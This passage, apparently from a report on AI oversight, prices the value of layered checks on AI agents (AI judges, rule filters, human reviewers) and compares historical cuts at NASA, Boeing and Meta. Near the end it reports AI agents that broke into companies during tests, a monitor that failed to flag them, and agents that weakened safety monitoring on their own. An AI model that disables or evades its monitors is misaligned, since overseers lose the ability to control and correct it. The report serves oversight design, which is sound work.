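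Telling people they are accountable may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave some airline pilots in a flight simulation extra accountability for their performance, and it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. In Skitka's crew experiment, neither an instruction to verify the aid's directions nor an on-screen reminder had a significant effect. Training that explained the typical errors reduced the wrong instructions people followed from 3.8 to 2.6 of six, but didn't help them notice events the aid had failed to announce. A reviewer behind an AI judge has to notice that kind of omission, so a firm should test its training on harmful actions the judge has allowed.

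## Converting prevented failures into money

To decide whether to keep a layer, a firm has to compare the losses the layer prevents with its cost. For a rough answer, a flat cost is enough, such as the $60,000 a year for an AI judge in the earlier examples. A fuller valuation splits the cost into parts because they grow at different rates. The costs of computing and delay grow with the total number of actions the agent takes, the cost of false alarms grows with the number of harmless actions, and the cost of upkeep barely grows.

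### A second judge and a rule filter, priced in full

The firm in the running example has Claude Opus as its only judge and wants to add either Claude Haiku or the rule filter. Suppose that each year its agent makes 200 harmful attempts and takes 100,000 harmless actions, and that each miss costs $100,000, twice the earlier figure. These numbers and the unit costs below are invented.

At the miss rates in Yang's test (counting "review" as a catch), adding Haiku would prevent 10.7 misses a year, worth $1.07 million. If the two judges' misses were unrelated, it would prevent 18.9, worth $1.89 million. Adding the filter instead would prevent 18.6, worth $1.86 million.

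On Yang's 379 harmless actions, adding Haiku to Opus would create between 2 and 18 new false alarms (0.5% to 4.7%), depending on how many of the two judges' false alarms overlap. The filter stopped 17 of 246 harmless actions, excluding the collection used to tune it, and Opus also flagged at most one of those 17. Adding the filter to Opus would therefore create new false alarms on 6.5% to 6.9% of harmless actions. Suppose each false alarm costs $10, or ten minutes of a worker's time at $60 an hour.

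Computing is cheap by comparison. Yang's main run used about 7,200 input tokens (fragments of text) and 350 output tokens per verdict, and a later run used about 31,000 input and 160 output tokens. At hypothetical prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a verdict costs one to three cents. The table uses three cents per verdict and a two-second wait for Haiku's verdict on each action.

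| Yearly figures | Haiku added to Opus | Rule filter added to Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented | $1,071,000 | $1,857,000 |
| Computing | $3,000 | Close to zero |
| Delay | $3,000 | Close to zero |
| False alarms | $5,000 to $47,000 | $65,000 to $69,000 |
| Upkeep | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Net value | About $1.0 million | About $1.76 million |

If the misses were unrelated, Haiku would be worth about $100,000 more than the filter. Given the observed joint misses, the filter is worth about $750,000 more than Haiku, even though it raises more false alarms. That advantage depends on the agent working mostly in areas covered by written rules.

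### When false alarms cancel the benefit

False alarms look minor in this example because the agent takes only 100,000 harmless actions a year. Their cost rises in proportion to that number, while the losses prevented stay the same. If none of Haiku's false alarms overlapped with those of Opus, adding Haiku would cost more than it saved above about 1.9 million harmless actions a year. The filter would cost more than it saved above about 2.6 million. If nearly all of Haiku's false alarms overlapped, Haiku would be worth more than the filter above about 1.4 million.

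A new layer is worth less if it misses the same failures as the existing layers, but it also costs less if it raises the same false alarms. Yang's DeepSeek judge and the rule filter each stopped 17 of the 246 harmless actions. They had 6 of these in common, all commands that looked like data theft or probing. Together the two layers would stop 28 harmless actions, compared with about 33 if their false alarms were unrelated.

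A judge's false-alarm rate can also depend heavily on how a firm runs it. In two of Yang's runs, with the same recorded version of Claude Sonnet, the judge stopped 6 and 76 of the 379 harmless actions. On the invented figures, those false alarms would cost $16,000 and $201,000 a year. The stricter run also missed fewer demands, 21 compared with 38. If Sonnet were the only layer, the stricter behaviour would prevent another $607,000 of losses and add $185,000 in false-alarm costs. Above about 330,000 harmless actions a year, the more lenient behaviour would be cheaper.

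Test sets may exaggerate how often safeguards block harmless actions. One of Yang's collections includes harmless monitoring commands that its developers deliberately made hard to judge. In a sample of real use, Anthropic's auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. Firms can measure this rate far more easily than a miss rate because they have plenty of harmless actions of their own.

### Why the best number of layers is limited

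*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies the same trade-off in organisations that decide which projects to pursue. The evaluators in these organisations sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough. A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones.

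An oversight stack in which any layer can block an action is a hierarchy in this sense. Suppose each layer misses 10% of harmful actions and stops 5% of harmless ones, and that the errors are independent. A harmless action then gets through n layers with probability 0.95ⁿ. The last two columns show what each new layer adds, using the same invented costs.

| Layers | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions stopped | Losses prevented by the last layer | Cost of its extra false alarms |
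|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | $18 million | $50,000 |
| 2 | 1% | 9.8% | $1.8 million | $47,500 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 14.3% | $180,000 | $45,000 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 18.5% | $18,000 | $43,000 |

Each layer prevents a tenth of the losses that the previous one prevented, but its extra false alarms cost only 5% less. The fourth layer would lose money even if it cost nothing to run. When misses are correlated, added layers usually start losing money sooner, because they catch less of what earlier layers missed.

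A firm can reduce false alarms by requiring several layers to agree before they block an action. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, given that evaluations cost money. Here are the results for the three layers above.

| Layers that must object to block an action | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions stopped | Yearly cost of both errors |
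|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 14.3% | $163,000 |
| Any two | 2.8% | 0.7% | $567,000 |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.01% | $5.4 million |

Letting any layer block an action is the cheapest rule here. Above about 400,000 harmless actions a year, requiring two layers to flag an action before it is blocked would be cheaper, but the stack would let through 28 times as many harmful actions. The formulas for joint misses also wouldn't apply under that rule, because no layer could stop an action by itself.

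### A layer with no unique catches

Suppose the firm also pays $300,000 a year for a layer that made no unique catches in a test of 560 demands. By the rule of three, the layer could plausibly prevent up to 1.07 misses a year. At $100,000 per miss, that would save $107,000, so the layer would cost more than it saves even at this upper limit.

That result changes if a few misses are far more expensive than the rest. Suppose 99% of misses cost $100,000, but 1% cost $100 million because the agent destroys or leaks the data of every customer. The average loss per miss is then

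0.99 × $100,000 + 0.01 × $100,000,000 = $1,099,000

and the layer could be worth up to about $1.2 million a year, four times its cost. The layer and the test results are the same as before, so the assumption about rare, very large losses (the *tail*) decides the case.

The $1.2 million is an upper bound, and the layer's true value could be zero. Estimating the value from a record with no unique catches requires a starting assumption. One old rule adds two imaginary demands, one with a unique catch and one without. This gives a rate of 1 in 562, or 0.36 catches a year, worth $391,000. A common alternative adds half a demand of each kind and gives $196,000. A $300,000 layer is justified under the first estimate but not the second, so the choice of statistical method could also determine whether the layer is worth its cost.

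| Chance that a miss costs $100 million | Average loss per miss | Upper bound on yearly value | Estimate with one imaginary catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $107,000 | $36,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $200,000 | $213,000 | $71,000 |
| 1 in 550 | $282,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $1.1 million | $1.2 million | $391,000 |

Even the upper bound assumes that the misses this layer prevents are no more severe than other misses. If the layer were especially good at catching the worst actions, it could be worth far more than the bound, and the test would hardly show it. If severe actions made up 1% of demands, the 560 test cases would include only five or six of them.

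The firm can deal with this by testing severe cases separately. If 1% of its 200 yearly demands are severe, it faces two a year. If the layer makes no unique catch in 2,000 seeded severe cases, the rule of three caps its value on such cases at 2 × (3 ÷ 2,000) × $100 million, or $300,000 a year.

### Can an invented tail justify anything?

Anyone who wants to keep a layer can raise the assumed chance of disaster until the layer appears to be worth more than it costs. If the assumed chance is 10% instead of 1%, the same layer could be worth up to $10.8 million. A reviewer can't easily disprove the assumption, because disasters are too rare to leave much data. This is a serious objection to using such figures in an efficiency review.

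Leaving rare disasters out of the estimate sets their probability to zero, which is also an invented number. Automated systems sometimes cause losses on this scale. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software cost the US firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in less than an hour.

The best reply is that people can check a tail assumption against actual losses. With Opus and Haiku, the firm has 10.4 misses a year. If 1% of them cost $100 million, it should expect a loss of that size about once every ten years, and a thousand similar firms would suffer about 100 such losses a year. If insurers and other firms see far fewer, 1% is too high.

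The firm also has to apply the same assumption to its alternatives. With the 1% tail, adding the rule filter to Opus is worth about $20 million a year, so the tail is no reason to buy the $300,000 layer before the filter. False alarms can also cause rare, very large losses. Suppose one in a million blocks an urgent security fix and causes a $100 million loss. Haiku could raise up to 4,700 extra false alarms a year, which would add about $475,000 to its yearly cost.

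These checks narrow the range of defensible numbers, but choosing one still takes judgement, especially for harms that have never happened. It helps to work backwards from the cost. Even at the upper bound above, the $300,000 layer pays for itself only if at least 1 miss in 550 costs $100 million. Managers can discuss whether that rate is believable without first agreeing on an exact probability.

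### Sources for the loss per miss

For ordinary misses, a firm can estimate the cost from its own records of repair work, refunds and lost sales. Published models mostly help with the structure of the calculation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an equation for the expected harm of an autonomous action. It also applies the Gordon–Loeb model, which economists use to decide how much to spend on information security, to controls on what agents do.

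The best-known result of the Gordon–Loeb model is that, under its assumptions about diminishing returns, a firm should spend at most about 37% of the loss it would otherwise expect. With Opus alone, the firm in the example expects to lose $2.1 million a year, so the limit on further spending is about $775,000. The $300,000 layer falls under that limit even if it catches nothing, so the limit helps set a total budget but can't show whether a particular layer is worth buying. Calculating the limit also requires an estimate of the expected loss.

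Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publishes official figures for some physical harms. Its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* lists the average cost to society of a case of injury or ill health, including financial and human costs. These values are very uncertain, so HSE recommends testing how much the answer changes with them. The figures could be useful for an agent that controls machinery, but there appears to be no equivalent official table for deleted databases or leaked passwords.

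### Which uncertainties change the decision

A firm rarely knows its correlation of misses or its number of demands precisely, so it should calculate a layer's value over a range of both. For two judges with the same miss rate p and a correlation of misses φ, the second judge's rate of unique catches is p(1 − p)(1 − φ). The table applies this formula to judges that each miss 10.5%, at $100,000 per miss. It uses three correlations: the observed φ for Haiku and Opus, and the lowest and highest φ among pairs of judges in Yang's test when "review" counts as a miss.

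| Demands a year | φ of 0.33 | φ of 0.43 | φ of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $316,000 | $269,000 | $189,000 |
| 200 | $1.26 million | $1.07 million | $754,000 |
| 800 | $5.1 million | $4.3 million | $3.0 million |

The second judge costs at most about $84,000 a year in the full valuation, so its benefit exceeds its cost in every case in the table. That would change only below about 16 demands a year if φ is 0.43, or about 22 if φ is 0.60. Estimating φ more precisely wouldn't change the decision, but counting demands might if the firm suspects its agent makes only a dozen harmful attempts a year.

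In economics, the *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. Suppose a firm spends $300,000 a year on a layer whose verdicts it has never logged. Managers think there is a 30% chance that the layer makes 8 unique catches a year, together worth $800,000, and a 70% chance that it makes none. Its expected benefit is $240,000 a year, so on average the firm would save $60,000 a year by cutting it.

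A month of logging could show that cutting the layer would be a mistake. If the layer is useful, it has a 49% chance of making at least one unique catch in that month. A single unique catch would show that the layer is useful, because a useless layer makes none. Keeping a useful layer for the remaining 11 months gains $458,000. Given a 30% chance that the layer is useful, logging gains an average of 0.3 × 0.49 × $458,000, or about $67,000. Running the layer for the extra month has an expected cost of $5,000, which leaves $62,000 before the cost of reviewing the log.

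Logging has little value when no likely result would change the decision. For the layer with no unique catches in 560 demands, another month of logging would add about 17 demands and lower the highest plausible rate of unique catches only from 0.53% to 0.52%. Seeded severe cases would be far more informative.

The choice also depends on how long it takes to restore a layer and how much that costs. If the layer in the logging example is useful, cutting it leads to a loss about every six weeks, and the firm could restore it after the first one. Suppose restoring a team of reviewers takes three months and costs $150,000 for hiring and training. Restoring an AI judge might take a day and cost almost nothing if the firm has kept the judge's prompt, access rights and tests. The table shows the expected gain in the first year compared with cutting the layer permanently.

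| What the firm does | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Logs for one month, then decides | $62,000 |
| Logs for three months, then decides | $82,000 |
| Cuts now and restores slowly after the first loss | $49,000 |
| Cuts now and restores at once after the first loss | $131,000 |

If a layer is slow to restore, the firm should log its verdicts before cutting it. Cutting first is better only if the firm can switch the layer back on immediately, losses are small, and someone will check whether the layer would have prevented them, because the firm would discover a mistake only after real harm. If the first loss could cost $100 million, the firm should log the verdicts or use seeded tests.

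### How regulators price prevented harm

Nuclear regulators have long had to decide how much to spend on preventing accidents that may never happen. In the US, NRC (2022) valued each *person-rem* of radiation that a safety measure prevents at $5,200. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a person-rem could be one rem to one person or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people.

The price of a person-rem, about $5,200, is a $9.0 million *value of a statistical life* multiplied by the risk of fatal cancer, which is 5.8 in 10,000 per person-rem. The value of a statistical life reflects what society would pay to reduce risks to health and is not a price on anyone's life. To use invented numbers, suppose a backup pump lowers the yearly chance of an accident by 1 in 100,000, and the accident would expose the population to a million person-rem. The pump prevents an average of 10 person-rem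 a year, worth $52,000. The calculation for an AI layer also multiplies the fall in the frequency of harm by the size of the harm and its price per unit.

NRC staff recommend repeating such calculations with prices 50% lower and higher, which gives the pump a value between $26,000 and $78,000. The 2022 document also explains when to use a higher price for rare accidents that would give some people large doses. The price covers only health effects, whereas before 1995 NRC used a single figure of $1,000 per person-rem for both health effects and property damage outside the plant. An AI firm may likewise need separate figures for harm to people and damage to data, because one average can hide a large difference between them.

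Britain deliberately tips the balance towards safety. According to HSE, an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is *grossly disproportionate* to the benefit. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment in a case against the National Coal Board. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), which summarises HSE's approach for pipeline operators, turns it into a formula. A measure is not worth adopting if

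cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

HSE has no fixed method for choosing the factor. Its rules of thumb include a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. It also says that a cost-benefit analysis can't be the only argument for rejecting a measure and can't be used to undermine established good practice.

*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* ("as low as reasonably practicable"), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes the test as mainly qualitative. An operator has to explain what more it could do to reduce a risk and why it shouldn't do it. Whether it can afford the measure is irrelevant. ONR also expects operators to consider new risks that a safety measure creates, for example by activating when it shouldn't, the equivalent of a false alarm.

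The British test is disputed. Nail (2025) quotes a 2011 judgment from the UK's highest court that called it "an unjustified gloss" on the law. A government-commissioned review in 2025 proposed a broader test of proportionality. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) explains that the broader test would include whether a safety measure might prevent a desirable activity, and that the change could affect other hazardous industries.

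In March 2026, the UK government promised in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to define gross disproportion in law for the nuclear sector and finalise any changes by the end of the year. In September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that only 10 of the review's 47 recommendations had made significant progress. Some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

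The disproportion factor could change whether the firm should keep the $300,000 layer with no unique catches. Without a tail, the layer's benefit is at most $107,000, so it costs 2.8 times the upper bound. The firm could remove the layer under a factor of 2 but not under a factor of 3. With the $36,000 estimate, the ratio is 8.4, and only a factor of 10 would justify keeping it.

The British test covers risks to people's health and safety, so it wouldn't apply to a deleted customer database. A factor above 1 may still be justified when a firm pays for a layer but its customers would bear much of the harm. If a miss costs the firm $100,000 and its customers another $200,000, counting only the firm's loss understates the layer's benefit by a factor of three.

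## When organisations remove duplicate checks

Organisations were removing duplicate checks long before AI judges existed, and few seem to have calculated beforehand what the checks were worth. Researchers in public administration and industrial safety have proposed several explanations for this, and some of their predictions can be tested against documented cases.

### Why useful checks disappear

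In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau attacked the common belief that overlapping government agencies are wasteful. He borrowed the multiplication argument from engineering and warned that a reform that gives every task to a single office leaves nobody to correct that office's mistakes. Jonathan Bendor, who applied Landau's ideas to American public transit in the 1980s, pointed out that a second agency doesn't have to be fully independent of the first to help, as long as the two don't always fail together. On this view, cutting overlaps should cause more failures, though perhaps only a few more if the checks mostly miss the same cases.

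Larry Heimann's 1993 study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger helps explain why an agency might make such cuts anyway. NASA can err by launching an unsafe shuttle or by holding back a safe one, and every extra approval it requires prevents some unsafe launches but delays more safe ones. Suppose NASA makes 1,000 launch decisions, and 10 of the launches would be unsafe. Each reviewer wrongly approves 10% of the unsafe launches and wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones, and their errors are unrelated (all these figures are invented).

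| | Two approvals needed | One approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe launches held back | 188 | 99 |
| Unsafe launches approved | 0.1 | 1 |

Dropping one reviewer avoids 89 needless delays and adds 0.9 unsafe launches. Managers notice the drop in delays within months, but the extra accident may take years to happen. An agency under pressure to launch will therefore tend to remove approvals, and at first the change will look like a success.

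Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described a more gradual process in 1997. People at every level of an organisation look for cheaper and easier ways to work, which moves the organisation towards the limit of safe operation. Duplicate defences make that limit harder to see, because breaking one defence has no visible effect while the others hold. Whether one department can safely relax a check depends on which checks other departments have already relaxed. Rasmussen's theory predicts a series of small cuts that each look harmless, like removing AI judges one at a time from a stack of four.

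Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, add that when a manager moves people from prevention to production, output rises at once, while the neglected problems take longer to build up. By the time the problems appear, everyone is too busy dealing with them to do much prevention. Managers are therefore likely to cut checks when they are under the most pressure, and to take the early rise in output as proof that the checks were unnecessary.

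These theories are mostly about organisations removing too many checks. But the hospital studies found that some duplicate checks by people add little protection, so removing one can be the right decision. Judging a particular case requires evidence about what the check was catching.

### NASA's inspection points

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes large cuts in inspections over the preceding years. After NASA handed much of the Shuttle's operation to a contractor, Kennedy Space Center cut its mandatory government inspections by more than 80%. Marshall Space Flight Center also reduced both of its sets of inspections.

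| Inspections at Marshall | 1990 | 2002 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the government | 49,000 | 13,700 | 72% |
| By contractors | 821,000 | 461,000 | 44% |

NASA based the smaller programme on past risk analysis. It had also come to see the Shuttle as a mature vehicle that needed less oversight. Board member John Logsdon called this a mistake, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

The records showed little about what the remaining inspections were catching. Between October 2000 and March 2003, inspectors at Kennedy had 141,127 opportunities to reject work and recorded only 20 rejections, a rate the board considered statistically improbable. Managers had discouraged rejections and told inspectors to help the contractor fix faults instead, and nobody recorded or tracked the faults handled that way. A reviewer who relied on the recorded rejections would therefore underestimate how many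 faults the inspections found, putting the figure at about one per 7,000 inspections.

The board's interviews confirmed that NASA's list of required inspections included unnecessary ones but omitted many critical items. Adding a check was difficult. Staff had asked for a final review of the main engines two years before Columbia's last launch, and NASA repeatedly refused because it lacked the people. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Columbia investigator says report didn’t go far enough*, Duane Deal, another board member, objected that inspectors had to justify keeping a mandatory check on a critical part, when managers should have had to justify dropping it.

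The board described the problems in quality assurance as "unrelated to the Columbia accident", which happened after a piece of insulating foam struck the wing during launch. It also found that parts stamped "ground test only" had flown on Shuttles, which is the kind of mistake an inspection should catch. But without a count from before the cuts, nobody can tell whether such mistakes had become more common.

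Duplicates can also do harm when people trust them too much. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, before the Challenger accident NASA had downgraded a troublesome rocket joint from the most critical category to one for redundant parts. Managers assumed that a second rubber seal, or O-ring, would hold if the first failed. Both failed on the morning of the launch from a shared cause, the cold, which had stiffened them.

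### Boeing's second inspections

In late 2018 Boeing told its machinists' union that it would drop thousands of quality checks. Gates (2019) reported in *Boeing revamps quality control* that the company planned to cut up to 900 of just over 3,000 inspector positions in its Seattle-area plants within two years and move the inspectors to other work. Mechanics would verify more of their own work with digital tools. For some jobs, inspectors would check one part in 100 or 1,000. Tully (2024) reported in *Boeing braces for battle* that, by the union's count, the 737 Max lost 3,200 of its 14,300 inspections between 2017 and 2019.

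Boeing's vice president of quality said company data showed that inspections were "at best 87 percent effective" at finding defects. An internal document gave managers another reason to remove inspections: mechanics would no longer have to wait for an inspector.

The 87% figure is a poor argument for removing inspections. An inspector who finds 87 of every 100 defects misses 13, about the same share as the rule filter missed in Yang's test. Without the inspector, all 100 remain unless a later test finds them, so the new tools would have to prevent 87% of defects to match the old result. Boeing's data showed 20% fewer defects per aircraft in 2018 than in 2017. A reduction of that size would leave 80 defects where inspection had left 13.

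Some of the jobs Boeing chose may have improved much more than the average. When Boeing introduced an electronic device for measuring gaps between the wing and the body of the 787, inspectors kept checking every aircraft until the data showed few defects. This is a good way to find out whether a check has become unnecessary, because the check stays in place during the test.

The reliability of the defect data was disputed. Inspectors told the union that managers had pressed them to have faults fixed without recording them. According to the union's newspaper, quoted by GeekWire, Boeing then used the lack of documented defects to justify dropping inspections. Boeing denied a general problem, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had confirmed a case in which employees repaired wiring after its final inspection and left no record. If practices like this were common, a check could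 look useless because people had stopped recording what it caught.

Boeing later reversed part of the plan. In 2020 the machinists' union, IAM, sent the FAA ten examples of inspections that Boeing had replaced with sampling or with mechanics' own sign-offs. In May 2021 the FAA found that all ten changes broke its rules and that some mechanics who had taken over inspections lacked the right training or certification. That month the union announced that Boeing was restoring important inspections and recalling laid-off inspectors. It also said that mechanics had often not known that an inspection was gone. Those mechanics may have kept relying on a second check that no longer existed.

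In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 Max in flight because four bolts were missing. Boeing had removed inspections before the accident, but their removal didn't necessarily cause it. Boeing said workers had opened the plug without the correct paperwork, and Tully found no evidence that anyone had told the inspectors about the job. Having more inspectors doesn't help if the work they need to check isn't on record. Boeing had also lost many experienced workers during the pandemic, which could have caused more mistakes even if every inspection had stayed. By early 2024 it had about 3,600 inspectors, 20% more than its peak before the pandemic.

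The FAA's finding is therefore good evidence that Boeing removed inspections improperly, but it isn't a measurement of how many more defects reached customers.

### The second pilot

Large airliners must have two pilots. Manufacturers have proposed letting one sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone for two hours or more, with help from more capable automation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as the current arrangement.

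*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compared flying with one and two pilots in many situations, such as fuel leaks and engine failures. It drew on published research, interviews, a large survey and two sets of simulator experiments. The comparison required identifying what the second pilot does, including things that are rarely recorded.

One task of a second pilot is noticing when the first has fallen ill, which took about 90 seconds on average in an earlier simulation. Rutten and colleagues found that sensors for heart rate, eye movement or brain activity were not accurate enough to replace the second pilot, who can also see sweating, notice odd decisions and ask questions. The second pilot also checks the first one's choices. In one simulator session, a pilot flying alone selected the wrong airport for a diversion, and the error remained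 until the resting pilot returned and they went through the decision together.

A sleeping pilot is slow to take over, because people can be impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot typically has 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask before losing useful consciousness. A firm that relies on an off-duty engineer to take over from a failed AI judge should likewise ask whether the engineer could act before the damage is done.

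EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two. The study did not prove that flying with one pilot is more dangerous. Manufacturers had not supplied details of some planned systems, and one experiment had few participants. The financial case was also weak. Rutten and colleagues expected new costs for equipment and training, but no savings unless regulators changed the limits on pilots' working hours.

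The agency now wants manufacturers to develop the new technology and use it first in flights with two pilots. While the second pilot is still there, airlines can learn whether the technology catches what that pilot catches.

### Cuts that nobody writes up

NASA's and Boeing's cuts are well documented because people investigated them after an accident or a dispute. An organisation that drops a useless check without incident has little reason to publish a report, so the known cases make removing checks look more dangerous than it is.

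Suppose 1,000 organisations remove a check and 1,000 similar ones keep it, and 10 organisations in each group have a serious accident in the next ten years (invented figures). Removing the check made no difference to the number of accidents. Half of the 20 accident reports would describe an organisation that had removed a check, and in each of those ten the removal would look like a plausible cause. The 990 organisations that removed the check and had no accident would not appear in any report.

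Finding a real effect would require accident rates for both groups, and no such figures appear to exist for cuts like NASA's or Boeing's. The Swedish mammography trial avoided the problem because its researchers planned the comparison before they removed most of the second readings. They would have published the result whether or not the change did harm.

These cases therefore offer little support for Landau's prediction that fewer duplicates lead to more failures. They better support Heimann's account of why organisations make cuts, since Boeing wanted to eliminate waiting time and manufacturers hoped to need fewer pilots on long flights.

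### AI checks in place of people

Until 2025, employees at Meta reviewed almost every new feature of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, children and the spread of harmful content. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would complete a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. People would still review some projects, for example if a project involved new risks or the team asked for a human review.

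Meta said the change would simplify decisions and that it was automating only low-risk ones, but the documents showed it was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Its chief privacy officer wrote that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". The passages The Week quotes contain no error rates for either the people or the software.

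The new process has a weakness that better software might not fix. The AI system depends on the product team's answers, and the same team later confirms that it has met the requirements. If the team doesn't recognise a risk, it may leave that risk out of the questionnaire and miss it again before launch. A separate reviewer could have asked a question that the team had not considered. Meta audits the automated decisions, but an audit after launch can only limit the damage.

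Anthropic published far more evidence when it replaced most human approval of Claude Code's commands with an AI classifier. In its approval experiment, people alone missed 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and the classifier alone missed 116, which is a strong argument for installing the classifier. Whether to keep the people as well is a separate decision that depends on the six commands only they stopped, which may be too few to justify the interruptions. A firm can't tell what its own reviewers still add if it knows only how many commands each check misses alone.

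### Review that shrinks without a decision

A check can also gradually disappear because the work grows faster than the staff. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. Ten months later they had roughly done so. With more engineers also contributing, the total number of proposed changes had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

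| Share of code changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of code changes with no human review has increased about ninefold, which is more than the percentages suggest. For every 100 changes before, 11 had no human review. There are now 310, of which about 99 have none. Reviewers comment on more changes than before, about 65 of the 310 compared with 39 of the original 100, but they approve without comment most of the additional changes they review.

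This is close to the drift that Rasmussen described. The company set a target for output but not for review, and it began approving some changes automatically only late in the period. Its main measure, completed changes per engineer, improved throughout and did not reflect the decline in human review.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed declined slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely than others to need follow-up review rounds. The AI reviewers may have caught most of what people used to catch. But many defects never lead to a reversal, and some problems, such as code that nobody fully understands, take longer to appear than the study lasted. By the end, AI was writing about 90% of the changes, and AI judges tend to be lenient towards work that contains their own kinds of mistake. The company could learn more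 by having people review a random sample of the changes that only an AI had approved.

### Safeguards that are switched off

AI developers sometimes run models internally without the safeguards they use for the public. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, October 2026) reports on a briefing by two researchers at the think tank GovAI. One of them, Alan Chan, said that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" in many cases and that this was potentially a factor in recent incidents.

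Anthropic said that when Claude models hacked three companies during tests, the models were running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off in a test from which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Switching safeguards off can make sense, because a test reveals little about what a model can do if a filter blocks every attempt. That reason applies to safeguards that make the model refuse a task, but not to a barrier that keeps the model inside the test or a monitor that only watches for an escape. OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face incident showed that the company's monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. It is uncertain whether the missing safeguards would have stopped the agents, but their absence left OpenAI relying on fewer layers, one of which missed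 the attack.

Removing checks also changes which miss rates are relevant. A developer may have measured the joint miss rate of all the safeguards on its public models, but run its most capable models behind only some of them. That rate then doesn't apply where a miss could do the most damage.

Agents can also remove safeguards themselves. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. An agent that treats a monitor as an obstacle to its task can disable a layer that managers believe is running. Firms can guard against this by denying agents access to each layer's settings and by regularly running seeded tests, since a monitor that suddenly stops catching known cases has probably been weakened.

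### Conditions that recur

The table compares the evidence available when organisations removed a check, let it shrink or considered removing it.

| Check | Reason for the change | Evidence on what the check caught |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle inspections | Belief that the vehicle was mature | Very few recorded faults, because inspectors were told not to reject work |
| Boeing inspections | Waiting time and better tools | Disputed defect counts, plus continued checking for at least one new tool |
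| Second pilot in cruise (kept) | More capable automation | Simulator flights and medical research |
| Meta's human risk reviews | Faster, more consistent decisions | No error rates in the reported statements |
| Human approval of Claude Code's commands | Interruptions and habitual approval | Six unique catches among 1,053 dangerous commands |
| Human code review | More code than reviewers could handle | Rates of reversed changes, which miss many defects |

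In most of these cases, the check delayed the people whose output management was measuring. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, and Boeing was raising production while it planned to remove inspections. Organisations often made the change when they introduced a new technology, which let managers describe it as an improvement in quality as well as a saving. That may be true, but it is hard to verify if the old check ends on the day the new one starts.

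Studies that looked directly at what the person contributed gave better evidence, but they did not always favour keeping the check. The simulator studies supported keeping the second pilot, while Anthropic's experiment supported dropping routine approvals.

Whether a check is kept also often depends on who has the burden of proof, because there is usually too little evidence about rare failures to prove either that the check is needed or that removing it is safe. EASA required evidence that one pilot would be as safe as two, and the second pilot stayed because this was uncertain. At Kennedy, inspectors had to show that a check was needed, so the same degree of uncertainty would have counted against it.

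### One budget cut as a common cause

Several layers of checks can disappear together if they depend on the same budget, even when they involve different people and methods. NASA cut the Shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, according to Warwick. Government inspections fell sharply at most NASA centres. At Marshall, contractor inspections that might have caught what the government's inspectors missed also fell sharply. The Shuttle programme also paid for most of the safety staff who were supposed to advise it independently.

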